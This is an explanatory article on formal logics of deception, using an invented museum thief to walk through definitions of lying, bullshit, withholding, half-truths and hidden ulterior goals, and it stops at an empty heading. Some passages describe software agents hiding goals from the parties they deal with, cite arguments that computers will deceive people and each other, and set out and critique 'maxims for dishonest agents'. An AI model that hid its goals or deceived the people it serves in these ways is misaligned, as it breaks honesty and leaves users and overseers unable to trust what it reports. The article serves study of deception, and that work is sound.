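# Formal models of deception by agents that hide their goals

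## Agents, beliefs and hidden goals

Formal models of deception describe, in logic or mathematics, how one agent makes another believe something false. In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a robot or a program that bids in auctions. The deceiver is the agent that tries to cause the false belief, and the target is the agent it tries to deceive. The deceiver usually has a further goal, and in many of the models it hides that goal and uses the target's false belief to reach it.

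Several fields have built formal models of deception. Logicians write down what each agent believes and intends. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of computer science that computes sequences of actions leading to a goal, work out which lies would get the deceiver what it wants. Game theorists ask whether a target that expects deception can still be deceived, and other researchers use causal models to trace how a signal changes what its receiver does. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, trace the interest in deception within artificial intelligence back to Turing's imitation game, in which a computer has to convince a judge that it is human.

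### A thief and a guard

In an invented example, a thief wants a painting that hangs in a museum. She tells the guard at the side door that she has come to repair the alarm. She has hidden her burglar's tools, including a glass cutter, under a cloth at the bottom of her bag. The guard lets her in and goes back to his desk, and she leaves with the painting.

Her top-level goal, the outcome she ultimately wants and keeps from the guard, is to have the painting. Some papers call this the ulterior goal. The false belief she needs him to hold is only that she has come to repair the alarm. He need not think about the painting at all. Telling him the story is a mendacious act, which means communicating something she believes to be false so that he will believe it. Hiding the tools is a concealing act, because it keeps him from learning something true.

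She can fail in two ways, one worse than the other. The guard may doubt her, ask for a work order and send her away, and she loses an afternoon. Or he may find the cutter and realise what she is doing. After this second failure, called discovery, she loses the painting, probably her freedom, and any chance that this guard will believe her next story.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

A formal model of the thief has to represent what she believes and what she wants. The usual starting point is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, argue for its three components from an engineering problem, scheduling aircraft arrivals at an airport. A scheduling system gets wind readings from only some aircraft at some moments, so it has to store an estimate of everything else, which serves as its beliefs. Its desires are its objectives, such as landing one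 flight at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while landing as many aircraft as possible. It may be unable to meet all of them.

The system also needs intentions, because conditions change while it computes and acts. If it recalculates its best choice after every change, it spends its time computing. If it always finishes its first plan, that plan may no longer suit the weather. Rao and Georgeff therefore store the chosen course of action as a separate component, the intention, which the system keeps to until something significant changes. The thief has the same structure. She desires the painting and her freedom, believes that the guard controls the door, and has settled on one of several ways in.

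None of this requires a human mind. Rao and Georgeff note that a program's beliefs can be a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses a looser test, under which a system counts as having a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by modelling it as an agent with that belief.

Deception gives a further reason to model what goes on inside an agent. In *Deception*, Sarkadi imagines someone who hates tea but drinks it every day in front of a friend. The friend rationally concludes that this person likes tea, and more days of the same behaviour would only strengthen the mistake. A model of behaviour alone cannot represent the hidden intention, so Sarkadi builds on BDI agents. The argument is strongest when the deceiver controls everything the observer sees. A friend who once caught the tea drinker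 alone with a coffee would have some reason to doubt that conclusion.

### Belief as truth in possible worlds

Logicians define "believes" precisely using an idea that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed in 1962 and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains. A possible world is one way things could be, with each proposition of interest either true or false. An agent with incomplete information cannot tell which world is actual, so it considers several possible. The formula B_a p means "agent a believes p" and is true when p is true in every world that a considers possible. If p is true in some of those worlds and false in others, a believes neither p nor its negation, ¬p.

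Let a be the thief and b the guard. Let p stand for "a has come to repair the alarm" and q for "there is a glass cutter in a's bag". Each proposition can be true or false, so there are four possible worlds. Suppose that, before the thief says anything, the guard assumes that nobody who repairs alarms carries a glass cutter. This assumption rules out the world in which p and q are both true.

| World | p | q | Guard, before she speaks | Guard, once he believes her | Guard, had he seen the cutter first |
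|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | true | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| w2 | true | false | possible | possible | ruled out |
| w3 (actual) | false | true | possible | ruled out | possible |
| w4 | false | false | possible | ruled out | ruled out |

Before she speaks, the guard has no belief about p either way. Once he believes her, only w2 is left, so B_b p is true. He also forms a second false belief, that her bag holds no cutter, although she never mentioned the bag. The last column shows why she conceals the cutter. If he had seen it first, only w3 would have been left, and in w3 she is not a repairer.

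In the middle stage, the actual world is no longer among those the guard considers possible. Standard models of knowledge rule this out because whatever an agent knows must be true, so they cannot represent a deceived agent. The usual logic of belief, KD45, allows false beliefs because it requires only that an agent's beliefs be consistent and that the agent be right about what it does and does not believe.

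Intention works the same way. I_a p, "a intends p", is true when p holds in every world compatible with what a intends. In the logic of Sakama and colleagues, if a intends p, then a also believes that it intends p, so an agent cannot intend to deceive without believing that it intends to.

The operators can also be nested. B_a B_b p means that a believes that b believes p. The thief considers only w3 possible, since she knows she is a thief. At w3, the guard considers only w2 possible, and p is true in w2. So B_a B_b p holds, and she is right to think that her story has worked. B_b B_a p also holds, because the guard considers only w2 possible, and there she is a repairer and knows it. He therefore believes that she believes what she told him. A formula can also combine intention and belief. I_a B_b p means that she intends him to believe p, which is her aim when she speaks.

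A nested belief is a small part of a theory of mind, which is an agent's model of what another agent believes, wants and will infer. Sarkadi holds that deceiving requires a theory of mind and that lying does not, and gives a simple schema in which the deceiver wants the target to believe r. The deceiver knows that p is false and that the target accepts "if p, then r". It says p, and the target infers r on its own. In the museum example, r might be "this woman may go in without an escort". The thief can choose her lie well only because she has a belief about the guard's rules. An agent's depth of reasoning is the number of levels of "I think that you think" it can represent, and the schema needs very few.

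In a possible-worlds model, an agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible. Anything that follows logically from those beliefs is also true in all those worlds, so the agent believes every consequence of its beliefs. Sakama and colleagues call this idealisation a fundamental difficulty of the approach and do not resolve it. It matters particularly for deception because the target never makes an error of reasoning. People often fall for a story because they fail to put two facts together, and these models cannot represent such cases.

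### Lying and deceiving

The traditional philosophical definition of deception is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false (James Edwin Mahon, *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). Thomas Carson weakens the last condition, requiring only that the deceiver not believe it to be true. If a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe intentionally convinces a woman that it is, and the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her under Carson's definition but not under the traditional one. In the notation above, the traditional definition requires B_a ¬p and Carson's requires ¬B_a p.

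The word "intentionally" excludes accidents. Someone who announces a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, may leave a listener expecting a talk on C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would call the listener misled and keep "deceived" for deliberate cases. Some do not, and *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception only by a signal's effects. Mahon also requires that the false belief come about through evidence. On his account, a man who drugs his friend into believing in vampires has not deceived him about vampires, but he would have if the friend had come to believe in them by reading a fraudulent book the man wrote.

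On the traditional definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person with the intention that this person believe it. The listener doesn't have to believe it, so a girl who lies to her mother about having no homework has still lied if her mother doesn't believe her. "Deceive", however, is an achievement verb, like "win", so there is no deception unless the target has a false belief as a result. Like a lie, an attempt at deception depends only on the deceiver's beliefs, intentions and acts, while its success also depends on the target. The guard who asks for a work order has been lied to, and someone has tried to deceive him, but he has not been deceived.

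A lie can fail because its listener believes it. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta thinks that his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding with his cousins, and tells his interrogators that Gris is in the cemetery. But Gris is in fact there, so the interrogators, who believe Ibbieta, form a true belief and arrest Gris. In *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) call this an erroneous lie, a statement that is dishonest but true.

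An agent can also deceive without lying, because deception does not require a statement. Someone can put on a police uniform, or pack a bag as if for a holiday to catch a thief in the act. The museum thief could have worn a repair firm's overalls and said nothing.

Philosophers disagree about whether the thief's concealment alone would count as deception. In 1977, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted preventing someone from acquiring a true belief as deception. The objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that ignorance is different from error. Someone who cannot name the capital of Estonia is in a different state from someone who is sure that it is Riga. The possible-worlds picture favours this objection, because a guard who has merely failed to see the cutter still considers the actual world possible, while a deceived guard does not. The label matters little for the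 thief's plan, though, because the hiding protects a false belief that her lie creates.

### The sincerity assumption

Programs that exchange messages have to agree on what a message means. The first languages for this purpose borrowed from speech-act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats saying something as an action. In this theory, a speaker who asserts a sentence commits to believing it. KQML, from the early 1990s, had acts such as "tell" and "ask-if" but no formal semantics for them, according to *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025). The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, supplied a formal semantics for such acts.

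The FIPA (2002) standard allows agent a to "inform" agent b that p only if a believes p and does not already think that b has a view on whether p is true. The intended effect of the act is B_b p. When planning, an agent that wants b to believe p can therefore look for a message with that intended effect, much as it would look for an act that opens a door. The standard entitles b to conclude from the message that a's conditions held, and so that a believes p. Whether b then believes p itself depends on its trust in a. These rules are reasonable for programs that work towards a shared goal. A footnote grants that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example when it protects confidential information, but puts such cases outside the specification's scope.

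The standard has no description of what the thief did at the side door. It was not an "inform", because she does not believe p. If the guard's designers followed the standard, he may still conclude that she believes p, which brings him close to the belief she wants him to have. He cannot check whether she believes it, because her state of mind is private. FIPA also lists as an unsolved problem how to show that a given program conforms to the formal model.

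Castelfranchi's *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other* describes legitimate reasons for agents to deceive. A buyer does not want its bidding agent to reveal the most the buyer would pay, and secure databases already answer unauthorised users with cover stories. When agents serve owners with different interests, some will do better by saying things they do not believe. The protocols that now connect language-model agents to tools and to one another do not restore the old guarantee of sincerity. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts the implicit semantics of these protocols with FIPA's formal semantics.

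The remedy in logic is to separate saying from believing. Sakama and colleagues add an operator C_ab p, "a communicates p to b", which can hold whether or not a believes p. Communication is sincere when a also believes p, written C_ab p ∧ B_a p, where ∧ means "and". If a also wants b to believe p, the clause I_a B_b p is added. The thief and an honest repairer both satisfy this last clause and differ only in what they themselves believe.

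## Lying, withholding and half-truths as formal acts

In the logic of Sakama and colleagues, a thief who says p, "a has come to repair the alarm", is lying because she believes ¬p. Sakama and colleagues define other kinds of dishonesty in the same way, as combinations of what an agent believes, what it communicates and what it intends another agent to believe.

### The operators and their axioms

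The logic's third operator, communication (C), is defined using possible worlds, like belief (B) and intention (I). C_ab s is true when s holds in every world compatible with what a has communicated to b. The message need not be in words, and b receives it as soon as a sends it.

These are the axioms that matter for deception, with → standing for "if … then":

- No agent believes, intends or communicates a contradiction. An agent that communicates s therefore does not communicate ¬s, and an agent that believes s does not believe ¬s.
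- Intention and communication, like belief, extend to logical consequences. An agent that communicates "p and q" also communicates p.
- An agent is right about what it does and does not believe (B_a s → B_a B_a s and ¬B_a s → B_a ¬B_a s), and in the same way about what it intends and what it communicates.
- An agent intends to communicate whatever it communicates (C_ab s → I_a C_ab s), so there are no slips of the tongue.

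### Lies

Sakama and colleagues write the traditional definition of a lie as

C_ab s ∧ B_a ¬s ∧ I_a B_b s

Agent a lies to b if a communicates s to b, believes that s is false, and intends b to believe s. The thief's statement at the side door is C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p. The definition doesn't require s to be false, so Ibbieta's accidental betrayal of his comrade still counts as a lie. It also doesn't require b to end up believing s.

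In *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, Heidenreich (2016) checked several formal definitions of lying against conditions from the philosophical literature. Heidenreich found that a 2010 version of the definition by Sakama, Caminada and Herzig was the first to meet every condition. Among the earlier definitions, Caminada's from 2009 did not include a hearer. In O'Neill's from 2003, the speaker intends the hearer to believe only that the speaker believes the statement.

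O'Neill's weaker intention does have a use. Sakama and colleagues borrow a case from Mahon in which an FBI agent has infiltrated a criminal organisation and the boss has found out. The boss tells the agent that there are no informants in the organisation. He can't intend the agent to believe this, because the agent is an informant. He can intend the agent to believe that he believes it. For such cases they define a lie about the speaker's own belief, or "lie about truthfulness":

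C_ab s ∧ B_a ¬s ∧ I_a B_b B_a s

If asserting s also counts as communicating "I believe s", the boss has told an ordinary lie about B_a s as well. He believes ¬s, so he does not believe s, and by introspection he believes that he does not believe it. He has therefore communicated B_a s while believing it false, and he intends the agent to accept it.

A liar usually wants the hearer to draw some further conclusion. Sakama and colleagues define a lie on s with an objective o as

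I_a B_b o ∧ ¬B_a B_b o ∧ B_a B_b (s → o) ∧ B_a ¬s ∧ C_ab s

In their example, a salesperson knows that a product is not of high quality. Let s be "the product is of high quality" and o be "the customer will buy it". The salesperson intends the customer to believe o and does not think that he believes it yet. She thinks he accepts that if s is true, then o is true, so she tells him s. The thief's story has the same form, with "this woman may go in without an escort" as the objective o.

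This definition no longer includes the clause I_a B_b s. Sakama and colleagues give the example of a woman who falsely tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove. She may not care whether he believes she is cooking, as long as he believes she can't talk.

In this logic, the conditional s → o is true whenever s is false, so a customer who is already certain that the product is poor also believes "if it is of high quality, I will buy it". A salesperson who knows that the customer is certain can therefore satisfy every clause of the definition with a lie that has no chance of working.

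The objective is also only a belief held by the hearer. The salesperson wants a sale, but the formula contains only the customer's belief that he will buy. The formula for the thief's lie likewise omits the painting she wants. Sakama and colleagues state that they do not study ulterior motives.

### Bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for statements made without concern for whether they are true. Sakama and colleagues define it by the absence of belief in either direction:

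C_ab s ∧ ¬B_a s ∧ ¬B_a ¬s

One example is a financial consultant, paid by the hour, who recommends buying stocks with no view on whether that is the best strategy. He doesn't mind whether the client believes that it is, provided the client thinks the advice comes from an expert. A salesperson on commission who praises a product she knows nothing about does want the customer to believe her. Adding this intention, written I_a B_b s, gives "intentional bullshit". The man who vouches for a bridge he knows nothing about is also an intentional bullshitter.

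When an agent communicates a statement s to another agent b, intending b to believe it, the statement is sincere if the agent believes s, a lie if it believes ¬s, and intentional bullshit if it believes neither. Every such statement falls into exactly one of these categories.

Statements that are each bullshit can form a lie when combined. Suppose a tipster has no idea which horse will win a race but knows that only one can. He tells a customer that the grey will win and that the bay will win, and intends her to believe both. Each statement is bullshit because he has no belief about whether it is true. But he believes that the two statements are not both true, so their conjunction is a lie.

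### Silence and half-truths

An agent withholds s when it believes s, does not communicate it, and intends b not to believe it:

¬C_ab s ∧ B_a s ∧ I_a ¬B_b s

A job applicant who does not mention a criminal record withholds information in this sense, as does a householder who will not tell a robber where the valuables are. Carson holds that withholding is wrong only where there is a clear expectation, promise or professional duty to give the information. Sakama and colleagues acknowledge that their logic can't represent any of these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count such "lies of omission" as lies, because they involve no statement.

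A half-truth combines a sincere statement with silence. In the example from Sakama and colleagues, John wants to marry Mary. He tells her that he has a permanent position at a company, which is true. He expects her to conclude that he will have a stable income, which he believes is false, because the company is almost bankrupt. Let s be the statement and f the false conclusion:

C_ab s ∧ B_a s ∧ I_a B_b s ∧ ¬B_a B_b f ∧ B_a B_b (s → f) ∧ B_a ¬f ∧ ¬C_ab ¬f ∧ I_a B_b f

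John tells Mary that the job is permanent, believes it, and intends her to believe it. He does not think she already believes his income will be stable, but he thinks she accepts that a permanent job means a stable income. He believes his income will not be stable, does not tell her so, and intends her to believe that it will be. Another version adds an objective, which here is that Mary decides to marry him. John may believe the objective is true, unlike the claim that his income will be stable.

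Every lie involves withholding. Suppose a lies to b about s. Then a also withholds ¬s:

- It does not communicate ¬s, because it communicates s and no agent communicates a contradiction.
- It believes ¬s, by the definition of a lie.
- It intends b not to believe ¬s. It intends b to believe s, an agent that believes s does not believe ¬s, and intentions extend to logical consequences.

A half-truth likewise entails withholding ¬f, the negation of the false conclusion f. Its definition already contains B_a ¬f and ¬C_ab ¬f. Since a intends b to believe f, it also intends b not to believe ¬f. John therefore withholds "my income will not be stable" from Mary. The formula contains no term for the company's finances, which he would have to mention to be honest with her.

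Lying therefore always involves passive concealment, at least when the liar wants the hearer to believe the lie. The woman on the telephone has no intention about whether the salesperson believes she is cooking, so the proof does not apply to her. A bullshitter has no belief about s and so has no truth about s to withhold.

Under Sakama and colleagues' definition, two half-truths that lead to the same conclusion always combine into a third. They say the two may not combine, because a hearer who gets both statements together may not draw the conclusion. That is plausible about people, but in their logic adding a condition can never make a conditional of this kind false. Someone who believes "if the job is permanent, the income is stable" therefore also believes "if the job is permanent and the company is nearly bankrupt, the income is stable". The definition's other clauses also hold for the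 combined statement. To represent how Mary would really reason, the logic would need a conditional that allows exceptions, such as "people in permanent jobs normally have stable incomes".

### Hiding an intention

Sakama and colleagues do not apply these definitions to intentions. But the definitions hold for any sentence, and a sentence can be about what an agent intends, so they can be extended to the thief's top-level goal. Let g be "a has the painting". She intends g, and she withholds this intention from the guard when

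¬C_ab I_a g ∧ B_a I_a g ∧ I_a ¬B_b I_a g

She does not tell him that she intends to have the painting, she believes that she intends it, and she intends him not to believe it. The introspection axioms make B_a I_a g equivalent to I_a g. If she intends g, she believes that she does. If she does not intend g, she believes that she does not and so, by consistency, does not believe that she does. An agent can therefore withhold an intention only if it has that intention, although it can withhold something false about the world that it mistakenly believes.

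Suppose the guard asks whether she means to take anything and she says no. This is a lie with ¬I_a g as its content. Since B_a I_a g and I_a g are equivalent, it comes to

C_ab ¬I_a g ∧ I_a g ∧ I_a B_b ¬I_a g

A lie of this kind can't turn out to be true by accident, the way Ibbieta's did. It also entails that she withholds I_a g, by the proof above for lies in general. She could get the same result with a half-truth, for example by saying that she has come to look at the alarm. That is true, since she has to get past it, and she can expect the guard to conclude that she doesn't intend to take the paintings.

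An agent cannot bullshit about its own intentions, because it would have to believe neither I_a g (that it intends g) nor ¬I_a g. If it intends g, it believes I_a g, and if it does not, it believes ¬I_a g. So any statement that an agent makes about its own intentions and wants the hearer to believe is either sincere or a lie.

This result depends on the strong assumption that agents have perfect self-knowledge. Isaac and Bridewell (2014), in *Mindreading Deception in Dialog*, mention carers with Munchausen syndrome by proxy, who try to convince doctors that someone in their care has a chronic disease. Such carers appear to have an ulterior motive that they cannot access themselves, which is impossible in the logic of Sakama and colleagues.

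The thief told the guard p, that she had come to repair the alarm. Her lie entails that she withholds ¬p, but not that she withholds I_a g. A guard who knew that she had not come to repair the alarm would still not know about the painting. A full description of her therefore needs formulas for both the lie about p and the withholding of I_a g. Even together, these formulas do not express that she lies in order to get the painting.

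### Maxims for dishonest agents

Sakama and colleagues also propose maxims that agents should try to follow when they are dishonest:

1. Lie as little as possible to achieve your objective.
2. Bullshit as little as possible to achieve it.
3. Withhold as little as possible to achieve it.
4. Never lie if bullshit would achieve it.
5. Never lie or bullshit if withholding would achieve it.
6. Never lie, bullshit or withhold if a half-truth would achieve it.

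There are both moral and selfish reasons to tell smaller lies. A small lie is less sinful than a big one, troubles the liar less, and brings a milder penalty if discovered. It also restricts the liar less, because anyone keeping up a deception has to watch what they say and do afterwards. And the further a lie moves the hearer's beliefs from reality, the more chances the hearer has to notice something wrong. A salesperson who can sell a product by calling it high quality should therefore not add that it is valuable. There is no maxim in favour of small half-truths, because a speaker who adds more true information conceals less.

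Sakama and colleagues rank lying as worse than bullshitting because a liar deliberately implants a false belief, while a bullshitter does not know whether the statement is false. Withholding is better than either because it introduces no sentence that the agent disbelieves, and a half-truth is better still because the agent communicates something it believes. If agents follow the maxims, others can judge from their conduct how far to trust them. A lawyer might tell half-truths and keep quiet about damaging facts but refuse to bullshit or lie, so catching the lawyer in a half-truth is no reason to expect lies. An agent caught lying has shown that it will use the worst form of dishonesty, so others can't trust it at all.

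Ranking half-truths at the top is questionable. If lies are worse than bullshit because the liar deliberately implants a false belief, the same objection applies to John, who intends Mary to believe something he thinks is false. His half-truth entails withholding and adds the intention to mislead. The ranking is easier to defend when half-truths are compared with silence intended to produce the same false belief, since a half-truth at least gives the hearer some true information.

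A more basic problem is that even a compulsive liar obeys the formal versions of the maxims. Under the formula for the first maxim, an agent a does not tell a bigger lie with objective o if it believes that both this lie and a smaller one would make b believe o. Suppose a told the bigger lie anyway. By introspection, a would believe that it was telling the lie. Since a also believes "if I tell this lie, b believes o", it would believe that b believes o. This contradicts the definition of a lie with an objective, which contains ¬B_a B_b o. In this logic, then, no agent ever tells a lie with an objective while believing that it works. The same argument applies to the formulas for the other five maxims.

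The problem arises because the logic does not represent time. A liar thinks that the hearer does not believe o before the lie and will believe it afterwards, but the logic places both states at a single moment. Sakama and colleagues note that a temporal or dynamic logic would better suit changes in the hearer's beliefs. The maxims still make sense in words, but building these formulas into an agent would not restrain it at all.

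### Unmeant consequences and hidden tools

In this logic, agents also communicate and intend the logical consequences of what they communicate and intend, including things that no real speaker would. When the thief communicates p, she also communicates "I have come to repair the alarm or I intend to have the painting", because p entails it. She believes this sentence because she does intend to have the painting, and she intends the guard to believe it because it follows from what she wants him to believe. Under Sakama and colleagues' definition, she has therefore communicated it to him sincerely. They recognise that the axiom for communication may be too strong, but they keep it.

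An agent that intends an outcome also intends what follows logically from it, but not everything it expects to result from it. A thief may foresee that a guard will lose his job over the theft, but not intend it.

The logic also cannot represent the thief covering the glass cutter with a cloth. Sakama and colleagues follow Carson in distinguishing withholding information from actively hiding it, but they formalise only withholding. With q for "there is a glass cutter in a's bag", the thief withholds q when she believes q, does not communicate it and intends the guard not to believe it. This formula is equally true of a thief who covered the cutter and one who left it at the top of an open bag and hoped the guard would not look, a difference that matters greatly to a guard deciding whether to search bags.

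A logic with an operator for action can express that the thief keeps the guard from believing there is a glass cutter. Heidenreich describes one in which E_a s means that a brings it about that s, so E_a ¬B_b q would express this if a is the thief, b is the guard and q is the claim that there is a cutter. *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations* (Leturc and Bonnet, 2020) develops an operator of this family for effects that an agent brings about deliberately. It defines manipulation as deliberately using a victim as an instrument while making sure to conceal this use from the victim. Concealing that use is closer to what the thief does to the guard than staying silent about a glass cutter is.

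### Ulterior motives

Isaac and Bridewell define deception by the speaker's further goal. They object that the 2010 version of Sakama, Caminada and Herzig's definition requires a liar to intend the hearer to believe the lie, which is disputed. For example, someone might lie to one person in order to deceive an eavesdropper. In Isaac and Bridewell's framework, every agent has a default goal, T, to say only what it believes. A goal that takes priority over T is an ulterior motive. A lie requires only an ulterior motive and a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief. The motive may be to make the hearer believe something false, but that usually serves a more important goal.

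The main example is a conversation at an office water cooler. Jones believes his colleague Smith has earned a promotion. Pratt says Smith got it by flattering the boss. What Jones should make of this depends on what he thinks Pratt believes and whether he thinks Pratt has an ulterior motive.

| What Pratt believes about his own statement | With an ulterior motive | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| It is false | lie | slip of the tongue |
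| Neither true nor false | bullshit | ignorance |
| It is true | paltering | honest mistake |

Paltering is close to a half-truth. Smith may really have flattered the boss, and Pratt may mention it so that Jones will draw the wrong conclusion about the promotion. Isaac and Bridewell add pandering, in which Pratt says something because he thinks Jones wants him to believe it. A politician who praises Michigan's trees to a Michigan audience for this reason is pandering even if everyone present, including the politician, thinks the trees are beautiful.

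Isaac and Bridewell use the speaker's motive to distinguish ignorance from bullshit. Suppose Pratt does not know why Smith was promoted. If he makes his remark to find out what Jones knows, he cares about the truth, so they classify him as ignorant, and Jones should tell him what happened. If he only wants to seem well informed, he is bullshitting, and explaining the facts to him is probably a waste of time. In the logic of Sakama and colleagues, both cases are bullshit because Pratt believes neither his statement nor its negation.

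A speaker can also have an ulterior motive for making a true statement. Isaac and Bridewell describe a patient who asks an emergency doctor for Vicodin, a narcotic painkiller, to treat a severe headache. Everything the patient says is sincere, and the headache may be real, but the patient may still want the drug in order to sell it. The definitions of Sakama and colleagues cover this case only if they are extended to intentions, as with the thief, so that the patient counts as withholding the intention to sell. In Isaac and Bridewell's framework, the motive already outranks T, whether or not any statement is false.

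The accounts disagree about white lies. *Reasoning About Deceit*, which summarizes the approach Bridewell and Isaac develop in their chapter *White Lies on Silver Tongues*, gives the example of one friend telling another, who sings badly, that he is the best. The speaker puts politeness above truthfulness, but both are standing norms of conversation, so Bridewell and Isaac treat this as a conflict between norms. On their view, deception proper begins only when some other goal outranks the norms, as when a used-car salesman puts selling the car above telling the truth. Sakama and colleagues would count the compliment as a lie as long as the speaker wants his friend to believe it. It is hard to maintain that nobody deceived the friend, since he then auditions for a television contest and the judges laugh at him.

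Bridewell and Isaac consider it an advantage that their account covers deceptive speech that is not meant to cause a false belief. However, their account requires a list of norms. A car salesman might argue that some exaggeration is normal in his trade and that every buyer knows it. Whether he deceives anyone then depends on which norms apply to selling cars. Sakama and colleagues don't need such a list because their definitions use only beliefs, intentions and messages.

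The thief's ulterior motive is to have the painting, and it outranks T. Isaac and Bridewell call a motive ulterior if it lies outside the norms of conversation, so it need not be secret, although hers is. They also argue that a hearer who detects a lie may need to find the motive too, depending on what the hearer has to decide. An emergency doctor can refuse a patient Vicodin knowing only that the patient is lying. A family doctor also needs to know the motive, because the right response is to send a dealer away but offer an addict treatment. The guard only needs to detect the lie if he is deciding whether to open the door. If he has already let the thief in, he needs to know whether she is after a painting or just avoiding paying for a ticket.

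## When the target comes to believe something false

The formula for the thief's lie is true whether the guard lets her in or sends her away, because it describes only her. It is a formula for an attempt. The obvious way to turn it into a formula for deception is to add that the guard now believes her. O'Neill's 2003 definition, which Heidenreich reviews, does this:

I_a B_b p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ B_b p

Three conditions are not enough for agent a to deceive b: a intends b to believe p, a believes that p is false, and b believes p. In Heidenreich's example, an inexperienced estate agent dresses like an expert so that a customer will take him for one. She does, but only because a friend has told her that he is an expert. All three conditions hold, yet the estate agent has not deceived her, because his clothes did not contribute to her belief.

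A definition of deception therefore needs a causal link between the deceiver's act and the target's belief. In 2000, Meggle wrote this link as the conditional C_ab m → B_b p, meaning that if a communicates m, then b believes p. But an ordinary conditional is true whenever its second half is true, so this one holds for a customer who already believes p, whatever the estate agent does. Firozabadi and colleagues, who studied fraud in trade, instead used the operator E ("brings it about that"). Their formula E_a B_b p means that a brings it about that b believes p, which makes the causal claim explicit but provides no test for when it is true. They also used a second operator for merely attempting to bring something about.

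### Commission and omission

A deceiver can affect a target's beliefs in several ways besides adding a new false one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a scheme that Chisholm and Feehan proposed in 1977, in which a deceiver produces each effect either by acting (commission) or by letting it happen (omission).

| Effect on the target | By commission | By omission |
|---|---|---|
| Gains a false belief | The thief tells the guard that she is a repairer | An employee lets a friend believe a news story that the chief executive resigned for health reasons, knowing that it is false |
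| Keeps a false belief | A parent reassures a child who has begun to doubt Santa Claus | A parent does not correct a child who believes in Santa Claus |
| Loses a true belief | Someone distracts a forgetful person to make him forget something for good | Someone sees the distraction coming and does not prevent it |
| Goes on lacking a true belief | Someone hides the part of the newspaper that reports an earthquake | Someone who knows about the earthquake does not mention it |

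Chisholm and Feehan call deception positive when the target gains or keeps a false belief, and negative when the target loses or lacks a true one. Critics who distinguish ignorance from error don't count the negative kind as deception.

Sakama and Caminada (2010), in *The Many Faces of Deception*, put this scheme into logic. As Heidenreich reports their formulas, they use E for bringing about a change and a further operator, F_a s, for letting s continue to be the case. The thief's lie and the parent's silence become

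B_a ¬p ∧ C_ab p → E_a B_b p

B_a ¬p ∧ ¬C_ab ¬p → F_a B_b p

In the second formula, a believes that p is false but does not tell b, and so lets b go on believing p. Replacing B_b p with ¬B_b ¬p gives the negative kinds of deception, in which b does not believe the truth.

The arrow has to mean something like "and thereby". If it were an ordinary conditional, the first formula would be true of anyone who never speaks. Sakama and Caminada describe deception as a form of nonmonotonic causal reasoning, meaning that further information can overturn its conclusions. Telling a guard p normally makes him believe p, but not if he has just seen a glass cutter.

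None of the eight formulas requires p to be false. By the first formula, Pablo Ibbieta deceived his interrogators when he sent them to the cemetery, even though what he made them believe was true. The formulas also equate commission with speaking, so they classify covering the glass cutter with a cloth as an omission. Heidenreich objects instead that the formulas do not require the deceiver to supply any evidence, and concludes that none of the definitions of deception in the review is entirely correct.

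### A lie as a change of model

Dynamic epistemic logic represents a message as an operation that turns one possible-worlds model into another. A model with two worlds is enough to show how a lie works. In the actual world, s, the thief is not a repairer, so p is false. In the other world, t, she is a repairer, so p is true. The thief knows which world she is in, but the guard doesn't.

| World | Thief considers possible | Guard, before the lie | Guard, after the lie |
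|---|---|---|---|
| s (actual): p false | s | s and t | t |
| t: p true | t | s and t | t |

When the guard accepts p, he stops considering any world in which p is false. World s therefore disappears from his column, but it stays in the model because it is still the actual world. In s, the guard now considers only t possible, so he falsely believes p. The thief still considers only s possible, so she still believes ¬p and also believes that he believes p. *True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2018) explains that the better-known logic of truthful announcements deletes every world in which the announcement is false. That logic can't represent a lie, because the deletion would remove the actual world.

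Let [lie p] B_b p mean "after a lies that p, b believes p". Before the thief speaks, ¬B_b p and [lie p] B_b p are both true, and the thief believes both. She can therefore tell a lie with an objective while believing that it works, which is impossible in the logic of Sakama and colleagues because that logic doesn't distinguish the time before a lie from the time after it.

The model above shows only the effect of the message. Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, adds conditions on the speaker. Her announcement is truthful, a lie or a bluff (his term for bullshit), depending on what she believes. He deliberately leaves out the intention to deceive, just as theories of belief revision leave out the process that made new information acceptable.

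The speaker and the hearer interpret a lie differently. Chiaki Sakama built on van Ditmarsch's logic in a 2015 account of deception, and Fowler, Thieme and Licato, in *Robotic Misdirection, For Good Causes*, quote two of its axioms. With "truth p" for a truthful announcement of p, and r for any sentence, they are

[lie p] B_b r ↔ (B_a ¬p → B_b [truth p] r)

[lie p] B_a r ↔ (B_a ¬p → B_a [lie p] r)

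The condition B_a ¬p appears because agent a can lie that p only if she believes p is false. Under the first axiom, a trusting hearer who is lied to comes to believe whatever he thinks would be true after a truthful announcement. Under the second, the liar reasons from the fact that she lied.

So a hearer who trusts a liar always ends up with at least one false belief, namely that the speaker believes what she said. Ibbieta's interrogators, for example, were right about the cemetery but wrong about what he believed. Whether he deceived them depends on which of these beliefs the definition of deception is about.

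### Hearers who doubt

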